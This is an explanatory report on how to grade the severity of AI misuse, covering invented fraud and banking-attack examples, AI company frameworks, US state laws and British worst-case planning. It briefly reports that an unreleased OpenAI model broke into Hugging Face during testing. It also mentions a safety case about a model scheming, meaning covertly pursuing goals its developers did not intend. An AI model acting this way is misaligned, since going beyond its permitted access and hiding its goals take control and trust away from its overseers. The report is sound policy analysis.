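# Worst credible harm or most likely harm: how to grade the severity of AI misuse

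## What it means to grade a misuse capability by severity

A threat model for AI misuse is an explicit account of who would misuse an AI system, how, against what, and with what resulting harm. Describing the harm requires judging its severity, which is how large it would be if it happened, regardless of how probable it is. Companies that develop advanced AI models use these judgements to decide which of a model's abilities need stronger safeguards. But one ability can lead to many different outcomes. The same help with hacking may end in a failed break-in, a stolen customer list or a week without electricity. Anyone who assigns a single grade has to choose a reference point, which is the outcome to grade by. An analyst could use the worst credible outcome, the usual outcome, or an average over all of them, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two abilities.

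### Threat models, thresholds and uplift

Threat modelling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes how developers do it. Analysts map the steps an attacker has to complete, called a kill chain, and state their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources. Then they write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique and the estimated impact. For example, a small criminal group with little technical training might use a model to write a malicious program, get it onto a hospital's network through a deceptive email, encrypt the patient records and demand payment. The harm would include the ransom, the cost of rebuilding the network, and perhaps the deaths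 of patients whose treatment came too late.

The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines severity as the magnitude of the damage or harm, and likelihood as probability. One common description of risk is the combination of the two. Severity can be measured in deaths, injuries or money. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a severity scale can also use harmful events, such as a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives harms to freedom of expression and democracy as examples of harms with no obvious price, and argues that assessors can still rank them by degree.

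A practical reason to grade severity on its own is that many of the gravest misuses have never happened, so nobody has a good record from which to estimate their probability. A regulator may therefore prefer to sort systems by severity first and estimate probabilities only for those above some threshold. Gasiola and colleagues call this a severity-first approach, and they show that a regulator who sorted by probability first would end up with a different set of high-risk systems.

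Severity grades matter most in practice for setting capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues define as model capabilities, fixed in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, is a model that would give a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. This threshold isn't stated in deaths or dollars, but it rests on a prior judgement about what people would do with the capability and how bad the result would be. Capability is an imperfect proxy for danger, which also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

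Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines the baseline as the documents, search engines and ordinary software that a determined user could get anyway. Researchers can measure uplift in controlled trials, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as comparing a group that has access to the model with a group that doesn't.

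Trials of this kind detect gains in skill, but AI can also change the number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines volume uplift as the total number of attempts with AI (attackers times attempts per attacker), divided by the total without it. If a model doubles the number of attackers and triples the attempts each one makes, the volume uplift is six. The additional attacks may be no worse than the old ones, in which case a grade based on the size of a single incident would not change.

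### The possible reference points

A misuse capability can lead to many different harms, so its risk is better described as a set of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, takes this general definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick. A severity grade reduces the set to one scenario or one number, which loses information that the full set would keep.

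*Maximum credible harm* is the worst outcome that remains plausible once the analyst has excluded far-fetched ones. Identifying it depends largely on what counts as "credible". According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely to occur, though developers must also avoid becoming too speculative. The Forum names no probability below which an outcome stops being credible, so two careful analysts can disagree about which outcomes to exclude.

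*Most likely harm* is the usual result of a realistic attempt. Many attempts at difficult things fail, so the term has two versions, one that counts the failures and one that doesn't. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models some cyberattacks as a chain of steps that must all work, so the probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. An attack of five steps, each with a 40% chance of working once the previous step has worked, succeeds about 1% of the time. *Per attempt*, with failures counted, the most likely harm of that attack is none. The same is true of every capability whose users fail more than half the time, however severe the harm when they succeed.

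An analyst who grades severity *per successful attempt* ignores failures and asks what damage an attack usually does when it does any. This separates a nuisance from a serious crime, but it leaves out how rarely the crime succeeds. The analyst must also define success. If an intruder gets into a company's network and the security team removes them the same afternoon, the intruder has succeeded at one step but failed to achieve their purpose. In the example below, success means any harm above zero.

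*Expected harm* is the average over all outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The word "expected" comes from statistics and does not refer to the harm that anyone should expect to see. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 has an expected loss of $10, a sum that nobody in that position ever loses. Analysts can compute expected harm per attempt or per year. For the yearly figure, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

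expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × average harm per success

They do this twice for each type of attack, once with AI and once without, then subtract the second figure from the first and add up the differences. The result is the harm that AI adds. It can come from more attempts, a higher success rate, greater damage per success, or several of these.

Probabilities, like averages, depend on whether they are measured per attempt or per year. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system is usually low, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates across users and over time. Someone who calls a harm "rare" therefore has to specify whether they mean per interaction or per year.

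Expected harm is an awkward measure of severity because it already includes likelihood. A company that graded severity by expected harm and then multiplied the grade by a likelihood would count the same probability twice. The other reference points also use probability, but only to determine which outcome is the usual one and which outcomes are too far-fetched to consider. Once the outcome has been chosen, its probability doesn't affect the grade.

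### Two invented capabilities

Suppose an analyst has to compare two AI capabilities. Capability A helps with payment fraud, which many criminals try and which often brings in modest sums. Capability B helps with attacks on banking networks, which hardly anyone tries and which almost always fail.

| | Capability A | Capability B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1 |
| No harm | 60% of attempts | 98.9% of attempts |
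| Smaller harm | 39%, at $1m each | 1%, at $0.5m |
| Larger harm | 1%, at $5m each | 0.1%, at $50bn |

The ranking then depends on the reference point:

| Reference point | Capability A | Capability B | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely harm per attempt | nothing | nothing | neither |
| Most likely harm per successful attempt | $1m | $0.5m | A |
| Maximum harm | $5m | $50bn | B |
| Expected harm per attempt | $0.44m | about $50m | B |
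| Expected harm per year | $440m | about $50m | A |

If failures count, the most likely harm is the same for A and B. If only successes count, A is worse. Of A's 400 successes a year, 390 cost $1m and ten cost $5m. B succeeds about once in 91 years, and ten out of eleven successes cost $0.5m. The other one in eleven costs $50bn, but a grade based on the typical success ignores it. The average success costs $1.1m for A and about $4.5bn for B, so B is worse by that measure. An instruction to "count only successes" therefore also needs to specify whether to use the typical success or the average.

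B's maximum harm is ten thousand times A's, provided that the $50bn outcome, which happens in one attempt out of a thousand, is credible. If an analyst dismissed outcomes rarer than one in five hundred, B's maximum would fall from $50bn to $0.5m, and A would be the worse capability on this measure as well.

The expected harm per attempt is $0.44m for A (0.39 × $1m + 0.01 × $5m) and $50.005m for B (0.01 × $0.5m + 0.001 × $50bn). All but $5,000 of B's figure comes from the outcome that occurs in one in a thousand attempts. Multiplying by the number of attempts per year raises A to $440m and leaves B at $50.005m, so A then ranks above B.

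Both yearly figures are expected values, but A's $440m is close to what victims would lose in any given year, whereas a year with a single attempt at B could never cost $50m. It would cost nothing, $500,000 or $50 billion. The TU Delft textbook notes that an expected value does not show whether many small scenarios or a few very large ones account for the risk. Engineers therefore often add a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage.

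Gasiola and colleagues describe a related problem. If a regulator intervened only where expected harm exceeded $100m a year, it would act on A but not B, although only B could cause a disaster.

Small quantities can also produce this kind of reversal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example that compares a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour with a ten-pound spill. A standard table of severity and frequency categories rates the spill higher. But the leak reaches ten pounds after 32 hours, and a calculation using the actual quantities ranks it above the spill.

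The yearly ranking of A and B is also fragile. If attackers tried B nine times a year instead of once, its expected harm would rise to about $450m and overtake A's. The same would happen if they still tried it once a year but the chance of the $50bn outcome were 0.9% instead of 0.1%. An analyst with no past cases to go on would struggle to tell those two probabilities apart.

Counting only uplift, the harm that AI adds, can change the order again. Suppose that criminals would have made 900 of A's 1,000 attempts without any AI system, with the same results, and that B is impossible without one. AI then adds $44m a year through A and about $50m through B, so B is worse by added harm, although A is still worse by total harm. About nine of A's $5m frauds would have happened each year anyway, so AI has not raised the worst loss from a single fraud, but it has raised the worst loss from B from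 nothing to $50bn.

Every row of the comparison is arithmetically correct, so further calculation will not show which one to use. Aven and colleagues hold that whether a risk measure is suitable depends on the situation, and that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk "but not otherwise". Developers' frameworks for AI misuse use different reference points, and it is still an open question which one should set the grade, and for what purpose.

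## What AI company frameworks and laws now use as the reference

In most published rules on AI misuse, a company or legislature first decides how severe a harm must be to count, then considers whether an AI model could lead to it. This is close to grading by maximum credible harm. But the rules differ on how severe the harm must be and on whether they test for the harm itself or for the model's abilities, and most give no figure for how probable the harm must be.

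Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may soon be replaced. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

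### How bad the outcome has to be

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a much lower bar. Anterola and colleagues report that both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200bn, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for money. Capability B, the invented attack on banking networks whose worst outcome costs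 $50bn, falls between the two monetary thresholds. If the loss counted as property damage, the attack would be catastrophic under California's law, but it would not be severe under OpenAI's framework unless thousands of people also died or suffered grave injuries.

California's law also requires the damage to come from a single incident. This excludes harms like those of Capability A, the invented payment fraud, however large their total. If criminals committed 10,000 frauds a year at $1m each, victims would lose $10bn, but no single fraud would come close to $1bn.

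OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't specify whether the harm has to come from one event or can accumulate over many, which makes a large difference for cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500bn a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100bn to $1tn. If a model made ordinary attacks 50% more common and damage rose in proportion, it would add $250bn a year. That would count as severe harm if damage can be added up across attacks, but not if a single attack has to reach the threshold.

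The framework supports both readings. OpenAI justifies one of its cybersecurity thresholds by citing the danger of AI "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", which is a concern about accumulated harm. But the company only tracks risks whose severe harms are felt as soon as the outcome occurs, or are inevitable because no remedy is feasible. That condition fits a single disaster better than a rising crime rate.

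Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on severe harm. Its framework mainly uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The glossary defines these levels but not "severe". Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. In the framework's misuse section, this tier applies only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

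A model that reaches only the lower tier needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but one that reaches the upper tier needs a safety case. This is a structured argument, open to scrutiny, that the developer has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Two assessors could agree that a model might help someone kill 200 people with a chemical weapon and still disagree about whether Google DeepMind must produce a safety case, because they draw the line between "significant" and "severe" in different places.

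*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also reports that Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case, in which the company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The safety case is about misalignment, not misuse, but it relies on the same term. In a separate 2025 paper, the company had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and had left it to society to decide which harms qualify.

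The reviewers objected that society has reached no such consensus, so the developer has to specify what scale of harm its argument covers, or outsiders can't check it. The reviewers adopted their own definition: losses above $1bn, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Even so, they did not apply their definition consistently. They cite two software failures to show that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 clearly meets their definition, with an estimated cost of $2bn or more in Britain alone. But the faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 lost more than $460m, which is less than half their threshold. The slip doesn't affect their main objection, and if anything it shows how easily the meaning of "severe" drifts, even when people have just defined it with a number.

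A definition of severity can also determine which capabilities a company tracks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying the risks did not fit its criteria, which include the definition of severe harm. It now handles them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind kept a similar category, harmful manipulation, with an exploratory threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. Without a definition of severe harm from Google DeepMind, readers can't tell whether the two companies disagree about how much damage a persuasive model could do or only about whether to call that damage severe.

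### What a model has to be able to do

OpenAI uses severe harm to choose which areas of capability to watch and where to put the thresholds. After that, its testers look for abilities. An area qualifies for the closest tracking if it passes five tests:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or the company can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm.
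- *Severe*: at least one plausible threat model in the area would produce severe harm.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

One plausible threat model is enough to pass the severity test, so OpenAI judges a whole area by its worst plausible scenario rather than by the usual result of an attempt. An area must also pass the other tests to qualify, however bad its worst case. Nuclear weapons, for example, are only a research category in the 2025 framework. OpenAI says that it can't fully study their development outside a classified setting, and that the need for fissile material and specialised equipment is a large physical barrier.

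Each tracked area has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if they create a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives a person with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

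In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a general goal.

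OpenAI's High and Critical levels correspond to different kinds of increase in harm. In biology, OpenAI associates High with more frequent terrorist attacks using known agents, and Critical with a new agent that could cause millions of deaths. Moving from an ordinary model to a High one therefore mainly raises the number of attempts and their chance of success, while moving from High to Critical also raises the worst outcome that anyone could achieve. An analyst who graded only by maximum harm might see little difference between an ordinary model and a High one, because skilled attackers already had access to known agents.

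OpenAI also based its first Critical designation on what a model can do. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of 1 September 2026, explains that the Astra model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The explanation includes no estimate of how many people would use this ability for attacks or how much damage they would do.

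The tests for these abilities are pessimistic too. OpenAI tries to measure everything an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software. It treats even that score as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model. A Critical rating therefore combines a severe outcome with a high estimate of what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

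Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by outcomes. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The thresholds for weapons and manipulation use almost the same phrase. Anterola and colleagues conclude that an ability could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's test depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow.

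The phrase "expected harm at severe scale" has at least two readings. It could mean that the expected harm itself has to be severe, in which case an assessor averages the harm over all outcomes and compares the result with a threshold. Or it could mean that the model makes severe events more likely, in which case the assessor counts only the part of the expected harm that comes from those events.

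Suppose "severe" means $1bn, the figure in California's law. Capability B adds about $50m a year in expected harm, so it fails the first test. It passes the second because nearly all of that $50m comes from a single possible loss of $50bn. A capability that led to 2,000 extra frauds a year at $1m each would add $2bn in expected harm and pass the first test, but it would fail the second because no single fraud is severe.

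How Google DeepMind sets its thresholds favours the second meaning. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. This procedure works backwards from a severe event and involves no averaging, so it is closer to OpenAI's method than the words "expected harm" suggest.

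The two companies also measure added harm against different baselines. Google DeepMind compares having a model with having no generative AI, while OpenAI's "net new" test compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anterola and colleagues record OpenAI's cyber thresholds as having no stated baseline. The thresholds' own wording doesn't include one, but the "net new" test applies to every area OpenAI tracks, including cybersecurity.

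Anthropic now has no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. In version 3.0, the company dropped the category without settling either. It still tests its models for these abilities, but the policy doesn't commit it to any particular safeguard if a model has them.

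### How probable the outcome has to be

The frameworks and the two state laws compare as follows:

| Document | Outcome that counts | What a model has to do to qualify | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Have an ability described as High or Critical | No figure; the path must be "plausible" |
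| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | "Severe" harm, with no figure | Provide uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No figure; the path must be "foreseeable" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (cyber only) | None stated | No threshold | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage | Materially contribute to the outcome | No figure |

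OpenAI treats a harm as plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway to it, and almost any physically possible pathway could pass that test. Suppose two attacks would each kill 2,000 people, but one has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given year and the other has a one-in-a-million chance. Both are severe and have a causal pathway, even though the expected number of deaths is 200 a year for the first and 0.002 for the second.

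In practice the second attack would probably not get far. OpenAI also requires a "real risk" of severe harm before it monitors a capability, and sets its thresholds where it expects a "meaningful" increase in risk. Both phrases give the company's assessors grounds to dismiss a remote possibility. But an outsider can't tell from either phrase whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough.

Legal language also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". California's law also uses the phrase "foreseeable and material", which sets no probability threshold, though a court might eventually set one. According to OpenAI (2026), the new document shows how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose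 AI, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The EU code is more demanding because it commits signatories to estimating both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, though they may do so in words rather than numbers.

Companies have a reasonable excuse for the missing numbers. A company that had to produce a precise probability before acting might act too late. OpenAI notes that experience with past models helps in judging existing risks, but that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its own assessments will often involve subjective analysis.

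The companies consider likelihood later, when they decide on safeguards. OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. Google DeepMind may consider how often people have attempted similar misuse, and it says safeguards have to be stronger if attempts are likely and can be weaker if they are not. It may also consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk.

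This order favours rare disasters over common crimes. If neither any single fraud nor the year's total is large enough to be severe, the company excludes Capability A at the first stage, before its thousand attempts a year would count. Capability B, with one attempt a year and a success rate of about 1%, can pass the first stage if the threshold is low enough. After that, frequency can only change the strength of the safeguards against B.

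The companies don't give a figure at this later stage either. OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's have to reduce it to an "acceptable level". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post about the 2025 version, says the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the new lower tier and the stricter security standard as improvements but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

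These criticisms are fair as far as the wording goes. One company might accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of severe harm, and another only one in a million. Both could truthfully report that they had reduced the risk to a level they considered acceptable, and readers of their frameworks could not tell which company had set the stricter limit.

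## The reasonable worst case in British emergency planning

British emergency planners also grade severity by a worst case, but unlike the AI companies, they estimate how likely it is. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other government departments, compiles a classified National Security Risk Assessment that compares dangers as different as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. The public version is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out in July and covers 95 risks.

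For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), this is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario describes maximum credible harm as a specific event, with a cause, a scale and a duration, so that someone can estimate how likely it is.

### How officials build and grade a scenario

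Each risk belongs to the department that deals with its subject, so the health department writes the pandemic scenarios. An older, undated methods paper for the classified assessment, since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes the procedure in the most detail. The department drafts a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk from intelligence reports, data or past events. It can consult its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics. Expert groups then review the risks that involve several departments. The Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, at that time the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, can challenge both the scenario and the scores.

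To exclude far-fetched scenarios, the methods paper generally requires evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event will happen in the next year. The paper later mistakenly gives this threshold as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. A deliberate attack can also qualify without a probability estimate if there is credible evidence that potential attackers have the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable to it.

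The AI companies' frameworks set no numerical minimum of this kind. But the British test is less exact for AI misuse than its numerical minimum implies. An attack with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given year would fall below the minimum, but could still be included based on evidence of intent and capability. AI misuse would probably depend heavily on such evidence, because nobody has the records needed to show that an unprecedented attack is more likely than 1 in 100,000.

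A scenario that passes this test isn't always included in the assessment. Its harm also has to be large enough to challenge central government, and officials may leave it out if a more likely risk would have similar effects.

Next, the department assesses the scenario's impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. In the older procedure, most dimensions had several indicators, each scored from zero to five. Human welfare, for instance, covered deaths, injuries, evacuations and the need for shelter. The 2026 register uses an overall scale from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

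The top score on such a scale can cover a very wide range. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which applies a similar method to health risks, gives the highest score for deaths to any scenario with more than 5,000. A disease that killed 6,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 600,000, so planners need the number of deaths as well as the score.

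The last step is to estimate the probability that this same scenario will occur at least once within a fixed period. The 2026 register uses five bands:

| Likelihood score | Probability of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

The period for judging likelihood is two years for malicious risks and five years for all others, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. This makes the two kinds of risk harder to compare. If an attack and an industrial accident each had a 2% chance of happening in any one year, the attack would have a 4% chance over two years and score 3 for likelihood, while the accident would have a 9.6% chance over five years and score 4.

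The lowest band is also much wider than the middle ones, each of which spans a factor of five. If the older entry test still applied, the lowest band could include both an accident with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance, or 0.005% over five years, and one almost 40 times as likely. The scale therefore distinguishes least among the rarest catastrophes, which include many of the feared misuses of AI.

Officials plot the two scores on a matrix, so a severity grade always appears beside its probability. The $50bn outcome of Capability B, the invented attack on banking networks, has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, or just under 0.2% over two years. On the UK Health Security Agency's scale, a loss of tens of billions of pounds is catastrophic, so B would score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood. The matrix would show that the outcome is very severe and very unlikely, which a capability threshold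 alone doesn't show.

Capability A, the invented payment fraud, fits the method badly because its harm builds up from many small losses. Under the older methods paper, departments were to describe continuous harms like this as an increase over a stated period. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2023), which the Inquiry also published, did this for serious and organised crime, but warned that such crime does harm every day even when it isn't rising. The government now analyses continuous harms separately, including the evolving impact of AI, but keeps cyberattacks in the main register as sudden events.

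The Cabinet Office admitted to other weaknesses in 2019. Officials could mostly estimate the probability of natural hazards and accidents from past events and models, but for attacks they relied on intelligence and expert judgement. This made them less confident in the result and tended to push malicious risks towards the high-likelihood side of the matrix.

Assessing a single scenario can also hide how likely it is that at least one event of the same kind will happen. The Cabinet Office gave the example that a severe outbreak of foot and mouth disease may be improbable, while an outbreak of at least one of the many other exotic animal diseases is much more likely. If ten independent diseases each had a 2% chance of an outbreak over five years, each alone would score 3 for likelihood, but the chance of at least one outbreak would be about 18%, which scores 4. An assessor who considered only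 an AI-assisted attack on one power company would similarly underestimate the chance of an attack on any of the many possible targets.

### Swine flu and the worst case as a forecast

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 and 2010 showed how easily people misread a reasonable worst case. Far fewer people died in Britain than the planning figure had allowed for. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response in 2010, was uneasy about such scenarios because people could take them for predictions. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, describes Hine's concern in *Module 1 report* (2024) and agrees with it.

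If planners choose a worst case near the bad end of what is plausible, most actual events will be milder, so a single mild pandemic is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. The Cabinet Office noted in its 2019 assessment that milder pandemics were more likely than the one in its scenario and that much worse ones were possible. But an official who has to announce the figure during an outbreak can't count on the public to hear those qualifications.

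Even officials can present a reasonable worst case without its own probability. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a briefing note gave the yearly likelihood of a pandemic as 3%, since there had been three in the 20th century, and the reasonable worst case as 750,000 deaths. Both figures may be right, but the 3% is for pandemics of any severity, and only an exceptionally bad one would kill 750,000 people.

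The 2019 assessment modelled its influenza scenario on the 1918 pandemic. If that was the only one of the three pandemics on the scale of the worst case, the yearly probability of 750,000 deaths is about 1%, which contributes 7,500 deaths a year to the average. Multiplying 750,000 by the 3% yearly chance of any pandemic would instead give 22,500. On the scale in the 2026 register, a yearly chance of 3% comes to 14% over five years and scores 4, while a yearly chance of 1% comes to 4.9% and scores 3. The method works only if the probability is that of the scenario itself, and even experienced officials can confuse this with the probability of any pandemic.

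### Influenza and SARS in the 2019 assessment

Covid-19 exposed a more serious problem. Before 2020, the classified assessment had only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans: an influenza pandemic, and an outbreak of some other emerging disease. These are the 2019 versions:

| | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Britain | 820,000 | 200 |
| People who fall ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
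| Past outbreak used as the model | Influenza, 1918 | SARS, 2002 to 2003 |
| Countermeasures | Left out | Contact tracing controls the outbreak |
| Overall impact score | 5 | 3 |

The influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the emerging disease scenario. Covid-19 belonged under the latter, since it was a new disease caused by a coronavirus related to the one behind SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). According to the UK Health Security Agency, it killed about 51,000 people in Britain in its first six months. That was 255 times the figure in the emerging disease scenario, even with a national lockdown from late March 2020.

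The planners' worst case was an influenza pandemic with a death toll 16 times as high as that of those first six months. It was severe enough, but they had wrongly assumed that preparing for influenza would prepare the country for other pandemics. Hallett found that this assumption had led officials to neglect the skills, technology and infrastructure that a different disease might require, above all a system for testing people and tracing their contacts that could expand quickly.

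The emerging disease scenario was hardly a worst case. It was based on 2013 advice from the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which described an outbreak on the scale of SARS as "likely" and "probable" and said it could not yet estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department then used this outbreak as its reasonable worst case, which Hallett calls a significant error. In this report's terms, the department had graded influenza by its maximum credible harm and every other emerging disease by something close to its most likely harm. The official reason for using a worst case throughout was to prevent such uneven comparisons.

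In the 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office gave the emerging disease scenario a low confidence rating and noted that a different pathogen, including an airborne one, might not behave like the earlier ones. But it kept the score and death toll for a small outbreak, even though the uncertainty was a reason to consider a larger one.

Hallett rejected the claim, made by several witnesses to the Inquiry, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) were recent outbreaks of dangerous coronaviruses, so a coronavirus that spread more easily was foreseeable. She accepted that no government can foresee everything, and that it had been rational to plan for an influenza pandemic and for a smaller outbreak of something like SARS. But she objected that focusing on these two scenarios had led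 planners to neglect the possibility in between.

They may not even have produced a plan for the smaller outbreak. Successive risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for it, the government disclosed no such plan for SARS, MERS or any similar disease. Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

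### Before or after countermeasures

The two scenarios also differed in what they assumed about the response. For influenza, officials left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. For the emerging disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The figure of 200 deaths depended on that assumption, even though the Cabinet Office described the disease in the same assessment as airborne, fast-spreading and hard to contact-trace.

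Mixing the two baselines can create a difference in severity where there is none. Suppose two diseases would each kill 500,000 people if nobody responded and 5,000 if the government responded well. An assessor who graded the first without a response and the second with one would report a hundredfold difference between equally deadly diseases. Some of the gap between 820,000 and 200 must come from this, though nobody can say how much without grading both scenarios on the same basis.

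Grading a harm before countermeasures shows how much the response has to prevent, but planners can come to treat that harm as inevitable. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who gave evidence to the Inquiry, thought this had happened with influenza, where officials planned for the deaths because the scenario contained nothing that would avert them. Hancock said it was a failure of "doctrine" to assume that Britain could not mitigate the risk. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed that officials had given too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but also thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

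A grade that takes countermeasures into account shows how much harm is left, which a minister needs to know when deciding whether existing protections are enough. But it can make those protections look unnecessary. If a disease kills only 200 people because contact tracing works, that is a good reason to pay for contact tracing. An official who sees just the death toll may conclude that the disease doesn't deserve much money, and if the tracing capacity is then lost, the estimate will no longer be true.

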